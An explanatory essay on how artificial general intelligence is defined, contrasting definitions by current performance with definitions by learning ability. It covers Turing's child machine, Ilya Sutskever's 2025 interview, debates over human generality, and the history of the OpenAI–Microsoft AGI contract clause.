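# Artificial general intelligence as a capable learner rather than a finished expert

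## What AGI, superintelligence and learning on the job mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with human-like breadth, able to take up law, bookkeeping or chess as a person can. Narrow AI does only one kind of task, such as chess. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds humans at most cognitive work. Researchers, companies and forecasters disagree about what makes a system AGI. Many look at what it can already do. Others look at how well it can learn what it cannot yet do, much as people expect a school-leaver to be able to learn a trade but not to know one already. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, argued that the usual idea of AGI goes beyond human intelligence, since people lack most skills until they learn them.

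### How developers build a language model, and what it can pick up afterwards

This dispute centres on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise.

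In pre-training, the first stage, the developer feeds the network a very large body of text and has it predict the next word, or piece of a word, at every point. For example, given "The capital of Norway is", the network assigns a probability to every word it might produce. If the next word in the text is "Oslo" and the network gave it probability p, the training program computes an error of −log p, which is large when p is small. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After an enormous number of these corrections, the network has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of programming, because all of these help to predict text.

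The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a maths problem or fixing software, and a checker (automatic tests, a human rater or another model) scores the attempts. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the steps that led to high scores more likely.

Once the developer releases the model, its weights normally stay fixed, and every user's conversation uses the same ones. The company may train a new version on these conversations and release it some months later, but the model a customer is using does not improve with the work.

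A model can still learn things, though not all of them last. Suppose a model helps a small firm with its books, and the bookkeeper tells it that one supplier's invoices are in Swedish kronor, not euros. The model will convert the sums correctly for the rest of the conversation. This is in-context learning, in which the model uses the text in front of it without any change to its weights. A handful of examples may be enough for a model to work out an unfamiliar notation this way, but the learning lasts only as long as the text does, so the next conversation starts without the remark about the kronor.

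The usual remedy is to save a note. The software that feeds a model information, keeps its notes and carries out its actions is called a harness. It writes the fact about the supplier to a file and shows it to the model whenever the books come up. The model reads the fact as if for the first time every morning, but with a fact like a currency, nobody would notice the difference. It is less clear that notes can convey skills that people find hard to put into words, such as an experienced bookkeeper's feel for accounts that somebody has tampered with.

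Changing the model itself requires training it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. The model then keeps the new habit without being reminded. But fine-tuning usually takes many examples and can damage the model's existing abilities, and an engineer generally has to set it up and check the result.

Continual learning means learning that continues after release and lasts, as a worker's does, and people disagree about whether keeping good notes could count. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes an agent's learning as its ability to improve its performance and modify its behaviour, which could cover a notes file as well as a change of weights. Kriuk (2026) is stricter, arguing in the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* that prompting, fine-tuning and looking things up all still need a person to choose the settings, and only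 change where in the process that person is involved. This describes fine-tuning well, but it fits notes less well now that many harnesses let the model choose what to write down.

### Where the word came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Gubrud warned that self-replicating molecular factories and advanced AI might spark a new arms race. He defined advanced AGI as systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" and usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The earliest known definition therefore includes both learning and doing, though Gubrud cared most that such systems could replace human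 brains in tasks from running a mine to planning a battle. He also noted that a factory could copy such a machine without putting each copy through twenty years of education.

The phrase came back in the 2000s, when Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested it to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who needed a title for a book of essays. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The AGI Revolution*, a popular retelling, people in their circle were surprised to learn around 2005 that Gubrud had used it earlier. Legg and Goertzel wanted a name for the goal of general machine intelligence, which most of the field had set aside in favour of programs for single tasks. For example, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the same year as Gubrud's paper, could not play draughts.

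### Two families of definition

A performance definition defines AGI by what a system can already do, as measured by jobs, tasks or test scores. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, and Michael Bhaskar gave a demanding one, under which an AI counts as AGI once it outperforms the smartest people at every human cognitive skill. The best-known one, in the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

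A learner definition of AGI is based on how well and how fast a system can learn to do things it cannot yet do. Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes one from the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss, in which AGI requires a system that can "autonomously acquire an extremely wide range of specific knowledge and skills". In 2019, the researcher François Chollet developed the idea further by defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

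Both families are much older than Sutskever's remark. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists definitions of AGI and related terms from 1976 to 2024, and some of them combine the two. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, wrote that human-level AI would imply the automation of most paid work, which is a performance test. But he argued against building a special program for each job and wanted general-purpose, educable systems that could "learn and be taught to perform any of the thousands of jobs".

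*What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, discusses Nilsson's employment test alongside one of Goertzel's. In Goertzel's test, a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as humans do and earns a degree. MIRI treated the employment test as harder. That seems right, since new graduates still have to learn how to do most office jobs.

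Superintelligence has had a steadier meaning. In the list that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compiled, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) uses the word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. David Chalmers (2010) described a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Bostrom's definition is about performance, so a system that had not yet learned any job would not meet it, however quickly it could learn one. Sutskever's use of the word for something that starts out like a bright teenager therefore sounds odd at first.

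Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, divide the well-known definitions the same way, into AI that can do tasks "out of the box" and AI that can learn to do them. They also sort the definitions by scope, which may be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. They favor the learner side and propose their own term for it, arguing mainly that a learner definition has a natural measure, the speed of adapting to new tasks. Testing a performance definition, they argue, requires benchmarking the system on everything, and the list of everything keeps growing. The advantage is probably smaller than they claim, because speed of adaptation has to be measured on some set of new tasks, and somebody still has to choose those tasks and keep them out of the training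 data.

Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that people are general. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, because it is not hard to write a program that plays far better. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that the brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory. Hassabis defends human generality by what a brain can *learn*, but they quote him defining AGI as a system able to *do* pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do.

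Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the six groups of definitions it considers, only those based on task performance supported the claim. The claim was not supported under definitions based on efficiency in acquiring skills, psychological test profiles or levels of capability. Under definitions based on economic substitution, it could not be judged without evidence about labour, and the sixth group does not allow yes-or-no verdicts. One author did all the sorting and scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so newer systems might fare differently. The more lasting point is that test profiles, capability levels and economic substitution all concern what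 a system can already do, so performance definitions can disagree with each other as well as with definitions based on learning.

### Turing's child machine

The idea of building a machine that learns, rather than one that starts as an expert, is nearly as old as the computer. Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) introduced the imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in written conversation. In the last section of the paper, Turing asked how anyone might build such a machine. He guessed that it would need about a billion binary digits of storage, and reckoned that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need fifty years, even if they never had to discard any work. He proposed that it would be quicker to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it.

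Turing hoped that a child's brain was something like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that a machine imitating it would be easy to program. He expected teaching the machine to take about as much work as teaching a human child. Because he didn't expect to get the child machine right at the first attempt, the experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution but hoped it would be faster.

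Turing thought the machine could be educated without legs or eyes, because Helen Keller, deaf and blind from infancy, had shown that teaching can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. He wanted to use rewards and punishments, with the machine built so that it would be likely to repeat what came just before a reward and unlikely to repeat what came just before a punishment. But he noted that a pupil who receives only n verdicts of "good" or "bad" can take in at most n binary digits of information. His example was a child who has to discover the text of a poem by guessing and is hit for every wrong guess. So the machine would also need a language in which the teacher could tell it things and give it orders.

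Current training has rough counterparts to both channels in the text used for pre-training and the scores used in reinforcement learning. It mostly lacks a teacher who responds to the learner, and it stops at release. It would be a stretch, though, to credit Turing with a learner definition, because his child machine was a way to get an adult machine, which still had to win the imitation game, a test of performance.

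### Two made-up systems

Imagine an economy with exactly 1,000 jobs and two AI systems. On release, the Expert can do 900 of the jobs as well as a competent professional, but it can never learn the other 100. The Pupil can do none of the jobs on release, but it can learn each of them in about the time a capable human recruit would need. Which of them is AGI?

| Definition of AGI | The Expert | The Pupil at release | The Pupil after learning 600 jobs |
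|---|---|---|---|
| Does most of the jobs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does all of the jobs | No | No | No |
| Can learn any job it cannot yet do, about as fast as a person | No | Yes | Yes |

Under the "most jobs" definition, the Pupil becomes AGI on the day it learns its 501st job, although its ability to learn is the same as it was the day before. The Expert can stop being AGI even if nobody changes it. Suppose that every year 20 of the 1,000 jobs, spread evenly over the list, disappear and 20 new ones replace them. Each year the Expert then loses about 2 per cent of the jobs it can do, and in the thirtieth year it drops below 500.

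The learner definition needs a condition about speed, because a Pupil that took three hundred years over each job could in principle learn them all, yet nobody would call it AGI. This is also why there is interest in sample efficiency, meaning how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given skill. The definition leaves open what counts as having learned. If the Pupil could do bookkeeping only by keeping notes that it had to reread every morning, some people would say it had learned the job, and others would say it only had a good manual.

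## Sutskever's 2025 argument that AGI overshoots the target

Sutskever made his argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview of 25 November 2025. He had left OpenAI, which he co-founded, in May 2024, and a month later he started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to build a safe superintelligence without selling lesser products on the way. Patel doubted this was wise, because engineers had made aircraft and Linux safer mostly by putting them into use and correcting the failures. Sutskever replied that even a company aiming straight at superintelligence would release it gradually. He added that the start would also be gradual because the system would still have a lot to learn.

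### From chess programs to the fifteen-year-old

He began with the terms "AGI" and "pre-training", which he thinks have shaped everyone's thinking. He says "AGI" caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI". Programs for draughts and chess could beat strong human players but do nothing else, so people wanted the opposite, an AI that could do everything. He doubts that the term describes any important end state of intelligence.

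Pre-training then seemed to supply the missing generality. Improving a chess program makes it better only at chess, but pre-training a language model on more text, with a larger network, makes it better at more or less everything, from translation to programming. It was natural to conclude that enough pre-training would produce AGI.

Sutskever thinks that the two ideas together "overshot the target". By the standard of an AI that can do everything, he said, "a human being is not an AGI". People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, so they keep learning. Anyone building a superintelligence therefore has to decide how much it should have learned before release. Sutskever imagined releasing something like a superintelligent fifteen-year-old, a great and eager student who doesn't know very much yet. People would tell it to become a programmer or a doctor, and it would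 start the job by trial and error.

Patel restated Sutskever's proposal as a mind that can *learn* to do every single job, whereas the OpenAI charter, as he remembered it, defines AGI as a system that can do every single job. He added that such a mind would join an organisation much as a human worker does. Sutskever agreed with both points.

The charter refers to most economically valuable work, not every job, so Patel overstated the contrast. His restatement also requires something no person can do, because nobody has time to learn every job and plenty of good electricians would make poor surgeons. If AGI overshoots people because no person can do all the jobs, then a mind that can learn all of them also overshoots people, though by less. This isn't a problem for Sutskever's proposal, since he was describing a superintelligence and wants it to exceed people, but it means he criticised the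 usual idea of AGI and then defined superintelligence instead.

Sutskever was also vague about what would make the fifteen-year-old superintelligent. When Patel later asked whether he had in mind extremely fast learning, a bigger pool of strategies or something else, Sutskever answered that people's intuitions differ, and went on to talk about how powerful an AI could be if it ran on a continent-sized computer cluster. The fifteen-year-old is the Pupil of the earlier example, but Sutskever never said how fast it would learn, which matters a great deal. A system that learns exactly as fast as a gifted teenager would need years to become a doctor. It could become superhuman only by learning more professions than one person has time for, or by combining what many copies of it have learned, a possibility Patel raised. A system that learns twenty times as fast would become a doctor within months.

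### The history of the word

Sutskever's story about narrow AI fits Legg and Goertzel's revival of the term "AGI" in the 2000s. It fits Gubrud's 1997 paper less well, because that paper was about an arms race.

Pre-training probably explains less than Sutskever suggests. He dates the age of scaling, when companies kept putting more data and computing power into pre-training, from 2020. Nilsson proposed his employment test for human-level AI in 2005, when nobody was pre-training large language models, and Voss's definition by learning is about as old, so people could already choose between the two ideas. Pre-training may have made Nilsson's idea look like something a company could buy. Sutskever said companies loved the recipe because they knew that adding data and computing power would give them a better model, while paying for research might give them nothing.

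Goldfeder and colleagues offer a different explanation. They suspect that people treat human abilities as the model of generality because the idea is flattering and because people find it hard to conceive of their own limits. Neither explanation is easy to test, and neither would show that AGI is a bad concept, since a word can have an odd origin and still be useful. Physicists still use the word "atom", which comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", even though atoms can be split.

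Sutskever thinks that reinforcement learning may now be undoing the impression that pre-training left. Developers pre-train on all available text, so they do not have to choose the data, but they do have to choose the tasks for reinforcement learning. He has heard that every company has teams that create new tasks, and he suspects that these teams often unintentionally take inspiration from the public tests on which the company wants its next model to do well. The model then improves most on tasks that resemble those tests.

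This is his main explanation for why models did very well on hard tests while their economic effect seemed to lag far behind, the puzzle that opens the interview. His example was a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologises, fixes it and introduces a second bug. When the programmer points out the second bug, the model apologises again and brings back the first. Models newer than those of late 2025 may have stopped doing this, but the mechanism he describes does not depend on the anecdote, because companies still have to choose the tasks.

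### Whether a person counts as an AGI

Whether Sutskever is right that a human being is not an AGI depends on the definition. He is right if an AGI must be able to do every job, since a good notary may be unable to lay bricks or read an X-ray. But if an AGI is anything that can learn a new job about as fast as a person can, people are the standard example.

His remark shows that the usual idea of AGI is wrong only if AGI ought to be human-like. Anyone who accepts that premise should find the argument persuasive, because it is strange to set a standard of human-level intelligence that every human fails. But many people who use the term don't need the premise. A finance ministry worried about unemployment wants to know when machines will be able to do most jobs. It doesn't matter to the ministry that no single citizen can do most jobs, because it is comparing the machines with a whole workforce.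 So the argument is strong against performance definitions meant to describe what intelligence is, but weak against those meant only to mark a point at which the economy will change.

Sutskever also grants people a "foundation of skills", so his recruit starts much further along than Turing's child machine with its blank sheets. A fifteen-year-old can read, hold a conversation, guess what a customer is annoyed about and notice when a task is beyond them, and an employer relies on all of this from the first day. A learner definition must therefore include some minimum performance, or the system could not take in what its colleagues tell it. Somebody would have to list the skills in that minimum, and although the list would be far shorter than a list of every job, people could disagree about it in much the same way.

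### How much less people need

Sutskever's most fundamental point was that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they do worse on cases unlike those in their training. Patel said that models need far more data than people do to reach a given skill and are also harder to teach. A senior researcher can teach a junior one a way of thinking by showing them code and talking through a problem, without scoring every step.

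Sutskever said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data used in pre-training. He said that fifteen-year-olds know much less than the model, but their knowledge is deeper, and they would not make the mistakes that AI systems make.

A rough word count supports the "tiny fraction" claim. If a child hears and reads 20,000 words a day from birth, the total after fifteen years is about 110 million words. Meta reported that it pre-trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, or about 100,000 times the child's total. Even if the child met 100,000 words a day, which would take about eleven hours of unbroken talk, the training data would still contain about 20,000 times as many words.

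The claim that people learn from a tiny fraction of the data is safe only for language, because the result can change if one counts everything that reaches the senses. If the eyes alone pass on a million bytes a second for fourteen hours a day, they pass on about 280 trillion bytes in fifteen years, whereas 15 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, make 60 trillion. The figure for the eyes is only an assumption, and most of what they pass on is repetition. As Sutskever pointed out, a small child spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. And Helen Keller, Turing's example, learned a great deal without sight or hearing.

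His other figure is less accurate. Sutskever credited LeCun with the observation that children (Patel said teenagers) learn to drive after ten hours of practice, and said that by then "you're good to go". California requires learners under eighteen to log fifty hours of supervised driving before the test, and new drivers crash more than experienced ones long after they pass. Ten hours may be enough to learn to steer, brake and park, but learning to drive safely takes at least five times as long.

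Even the corrected figure of fifty hours is only 1,500 miles at thirty miles an hour, while companies that develop self-driving cars have logged many millions. But those hours measure only the last step of learning to drive, which follows some sixteen years of watching how cars, dogs and cyclists move. Sutskever made this point when he recalled that his own eyes were probably good enough for driving when he was five. A language model can also need little practice for the last step after extensive training, as when it works out an unfamiliar notation from a handful of examples. It is therefore more useful to compare how far each can get with a little practice on something new, which neither word counts nor driving hours measure.

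Sutskever considered whether evolution might have prepared people for what they learn. He thinks it may well have done so for vision, hearing and movement, which our ancestors needed for many millions of years, but not for maths and programming, which did not exist until recently. He argued that if people learn even these reliably, they probably just have better machinery for learning. This inference is reasonable but incomplete, because maths may draw on much older abilities, such as language and a sense of space, and most people need about ten years of school to learn a modest amount of it.

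Sutskever compares two students to illustrate what the better machinery does. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever thinks that current models are like the first, only more so. Patel then asked what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours. Sutskever answered that he had known such a student at university and that they have the "it" factor, which names their advantage without explaining it.

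He did offer a partial explanation. In reinforcement learning as companies usually practise it, a model may take thousands of steps before it produces a solution, and it learns nothing until a checker has graded the result. A value function instead estimates along the way how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that the last few moves were bad. Sutskever said that teenagers learning to drive likewise sense from the start how badly they are driving, and correct themselves without a teacher.

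Sutskever suspects that emotions serve partly as a value function in people. His evidence is one case he remembered reading about, of a man who lost his emotions after a brain injury. The man still spoke well and solved little puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever also said that anything one can do with a value function one can do without it, only more slowly. So a value function might help explain why people need less practice, but by his account it would not give a model new abilities.

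### LeCun, Hassabis and the case for specialists

Sutskever's example of a fifteen-year-old who can become either a programmer or a doctor assumes that humans can learn a wide range of things. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks who co-wrote the 2026 paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, thinks that people overrate this range. In December 2025, about a month after the interview, Hassabis replied on X that "Yann is just plain incorrect here". Hassabis considers brains extremely general and accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

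Universal intelligence is Legg and Hutter's term for the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis seems to mean something weaker by general intelligence, since he allows a brain all the time and memory it needs. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has that much, and they also point to tasks that evolution never prepared us for. Walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is the reverse, because our ancestors needed to walk but not to play chess. Bats can navigate by echo, which people cannot do well. Goldfeder and colleagues think we feel general because we can't see our own blind spots.

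Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about time and memory. Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory, and LeCun and his co-authors are describing what people can learn in a lifetime, so both can be right. Sutskever's argument requires a much narrower kind of generality than either of them is discussing. His recruit has to learn jobs, and jobs exist only where some people can do them. People taken together are therefore bound to look general across jobs, however small a share of all computable tasks those jobs may be.

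Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They think a definition should be feasible, self-consistent and possible to assess, and they argue that each of the best-known definitions fails on one of these points. They say the OpenAI charter's definition can't be assessed because its list of tasks keeps growing, and that Hassabis's is inconsistent because it claims to be general but covers only human cognitive tasks, which leaves out physical ones such as walking. They admit that they have not settled what "useful" means in their own definition, and leave that debate to others.

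Their main argument for specialists is that resources are limited. If a system spreads a fixed amount of learning energy over more tasks, each task gets less, and with infinitely many tasks each gets nothing. A rival that uses the same energy on a few tasks should beat it at those. They also cite Wolpert and Macready's 1997 "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning or search method works best for every problem. Their example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which did so well because its developers designed and trained it for that one task. They conclude that we should use different AIs to fold proteins and to fold laundry.

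The energy argument works only if learning one task does little for the others. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a lot in common. Pre-training is the best-known case, since the same text improves a model at both law and programming. The theorem is weaker support than it sounds, because it covers every possible problem, including vast numbers nobody will ever have. A learner could do poorly on those and still be good at every job in the economy.

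They also point out that many large models send each query to a specialised part of the network, and they count this as specialisation. In a sense it is, but counting it makes their claim hard to refute, because whenever a broad model beats the specialists, they can say that it contains specialists of its own.

Sutskever told Patel that a superintelligence could be both narrow and useful, and that he expects many companies to run many such systems, one of them perhaps very good at litigation. He thinks competition will lead to this specialization, because once a company has used a huge amount of computing power and experience to become excellent in one field, a rival will prefer another field to starting from the bottom in the same one. Patel objected that a company with a human-like learner could put one copy on each job in the economy. Sutskever called the argument valid but said he had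 a strong intuition that things would not go that way.

Sutskever's specialists begin as the same kind of learner and become different through their work, as school-leavers do. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the differences to start in the design, with several kinds of model, and reject the idea that a single architecture will serve for everything. Their definition seems a little inconsistent with this, since a system that can adapt to beat humans at *any* human task sounds fairly general. Perhaps they mean that the ability to adapt is broad and each adapted system is narrow, in which case they are close to Sutskever.

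They disagree more clearly about using humans as the yardstick. For Sutskever, human learning is both the standard to reach and proof that it can be reached. Goldfeder and colleagues think comparison with people is useful early on but a distraction later, because the most valuable systems may do things that people can't. They also propose a training method, whereas Sutskever named no comparable one. They would train models on unlabelled data by having them predict parts of it, in the form of a compressed summary of a scene rather than its pixels or words. The aim is a "world model", an internal simulation that a system can use to plan in unfamiliar situations.

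### The forecast, and what he would not explain

Patel asked Sutskever for his forecast for "this system you're describing", which learns as well as a human and becomes superhuman as a result. Sutskever answered 5 to 20 years, which from November 2025 means between 2030 and 2045.

Sutskever's range is for when the learner arrives and becomes superhuman, not for when AI does most paid work. He expects what companies are doing now to "go some distance and then peter out" rather than get there, though he thinks they may still earn stupendous revenue from it. People who forecast AGI by a performance definition are predicting a different event, so their dates are not directly comparable with his. Patel's question also combined two events, the learner's arrival and the point at which it becomes superhuman. The time between them depends on how fast it learns, which Sutskever had left open.

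He gave no reasons for the range. When Patel asked how developers would have to rethink training to get a system that learns as people do, he said that he had a lot of opinions but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He did say that some principle of machine learning probably lies behind human ability. He took the fact that people can learn this way as proof that it can be done, but cautioned that human neurons may do more computing than we think, which would make the task harder. Later he said that nobody yet knows how to build such a system.

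Critics complain that Sutskever talks at length about what such a system would do to the world but offers no theory of how to build it, which seems right as a criticism of his forecast. Human learning shows that some physical system can do it, but not whether engineers will need five years or fifty to copy it, just as birds showed that flight was possible long before people built aeroplanes. Commercial secrecy is a plausible excuse, but it leaves outsiders with only his record to check, and success in research doesn't show that he can forecast well. He also said that when experiments contradict him, he is sustained by a "top-down belief" about how AI should be, which he bases on beauty, simplicity and inspiration from the brain. Good researchers may work this way, but it means that his confidence need not depend on his results.

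The criticism doesn't affect Sutskever's argument about the definition. People can ask whether AGI should mean a learner without knowing how to build one, just as they can say what a flying machine is without knowing how to make it fly. But the criticism does weaken the claim that developers will build a human-like learner first. If nobody can say how to make one, companies may well keep adding skills one at a time until their systems do most jobs, and so build the Expert before the Pupil.

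### What Safe Superintelligence has shown

At the time of the interview, SSI had raised $3 billion, which Sutskever said bought enough computing power to convince the company and anyone else that its ideas were correct. According to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), the chip maker Nvidia announced in July 2026 that it was investing in SSI after gaining rare access to its secret research. Nvidia credited SSI with several significant research milestones. Sutskever told Bloomberg, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up." The deal gives SSI about ten times as much computing power, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

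Bloomberg put the deal at several billion dollars. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a report by The Economist that Nvidia invested $5 billion and that SSI has raised $8 billion in all. The investment is some evidence that the research is serious, since Nvidia has people who can judge it. But Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI will spend much of the money on, and neither company has disclosed the milestones. SiliconANGLE noted that SSI had released no notable model or research paper when the deal was announced.

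Reports of a first model from SSI are rumour. According to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), a Chinese news report, the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast in early August 2026 that SSI planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted that he had just received access to a new model that would be the most important release of the year, but he named neither the model nor the company. Andrew Curran of the newsletter The Rundown AI then passed on what he called unverified rumours that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. Readers connected the three claims. Baker's and Casado's firms have both invested in SSI, which makes early access plausible but also gives them a reason to promote the company.

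Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, published on 26 August, gives the most detailed account. Sutskever said nothing, but unnamed experts told the Israeli newspaper that SSI's model updates its weights while it reads a document. If that is true, a bookkeeper could mention once that a supplier bills in kronor, and the model would remember it without a note. The experts believe SSI has stopped such updates from erasing older knowledge or safety restraints, which happened in earlier attempts by others. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, told Globes that there is no proof the model would be safer, and that constant learning might change its nature in unexpected ways.

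Baker expected the release by the start of September, but SSI had not confirmed one by early October. Singh's October overview of new AI laboratories gives SSI's funding and stated goal but mentions no model. Such silence is common among these laboratories, and fewer than 35 per cent of the 29 that The Economist counted had put a commercial product on sale.

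## OpenAI's definition of AGI, its Microsoft contract and the forecasters' milestones

OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Patel gave Sutskever a looser version from memory, describing a system that can do "every single job, every single thing a human can do".

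OpenAI's definition is easier to meet than Patel's because it covers only "most" work, but harder because systems must "outperform" humans. A system exactly as good as the average worker at every job would be AGI by Patel's definition but not by OpenAI's. OpenAI's definition also excludes tasks nobody pays for. And because it refers to "systems" in the plural, a large collection of specialist programs might qualify even if none of them could do more than one job. Still, both definitions are about what systems can already do, so Patel was right about the contrast he drew.

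It is hard to say how much work counts as "most". The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37 per cent of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46 per cent of all wages. A system that outperformed people at every one of those jobs but could not fit a pipe or lift a patient would fall just short of most work, measured by wages. It would easily meet OpenAI's definition as Fortune (2025) paraphrased it, which covers most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks.

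OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI more loosely, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The Pupil, which knows no job on release but can learn any of them, might well meet this definition on its first day, though it would plainly fail the Charter's test.

The Charter also makes a promise that depends on this definition. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and concern for safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping it. The Charter suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Because the trigger depends on a forecast, a rival's Pupil could meet it before learning a single job, provided that people expected it to learn most jobs within two years.

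### How a declaration of AGI came to have legal effect

In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which needed money for computing power. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The contract stayed private until it became an exhibit at the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter's definition is the same except that it refers to "systems", so a collection of specialist programs would have had a weaker claim to be AGI under the contract than under the Charter.

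OpenAI alone decided whether a system met the definition. According to the company's account, quoted by VentureBeat, the six members of its nonprofit board would determine when it had attained AGI, and such a system would then be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by October 2025, and Fortune reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

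Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that OpenAI and Microsoft needed a more concrete definition of AGI than the Charter's because their agreement depended on knowing when AGI had arrived. In December 2024, The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would achieve AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Willison read this as replacing the Charter's definition with a profit figure, whereas The Decoder described the figure as an addition to the test of outperforming humans. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so an early declaration of AGI would have been hard to defend on either reading.

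Microsoft (2025) announced new terms on 28 October 2025. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Less now depended on it, because Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Three things still hung on the answer:

- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if the panel had not done so by then.
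- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, although it could spread the payments over a longer period.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud, would last until AGI.

These terms gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and gave Microsoft a reason to resist, which probably explains why the companies wanted a panel. In February 2026 they said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed.

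Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the arrangement. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032, and OpenAI's revenue payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison took that phrase to mean the AGI clause no longer applied. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reported that there is no longer a panel or any formal duty on OpenAI to announce AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that a dispute over cloud computing led to the change. OpenAI wanted to sell through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft thought this might break their contract.

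OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since confirmed that the clause is gone. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that when the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, he told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in an exchange that Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes from The New Stack. Under the terms the companies dropped in April, a formal declaration would have started a process with billions of dollars at stake, and a panel would have had to compare Astra with human workers. Brockman's remark had no such consequence, so it is weaker evidence than a formal declaration would have been that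 anyone had checked whether Astra met the definition.

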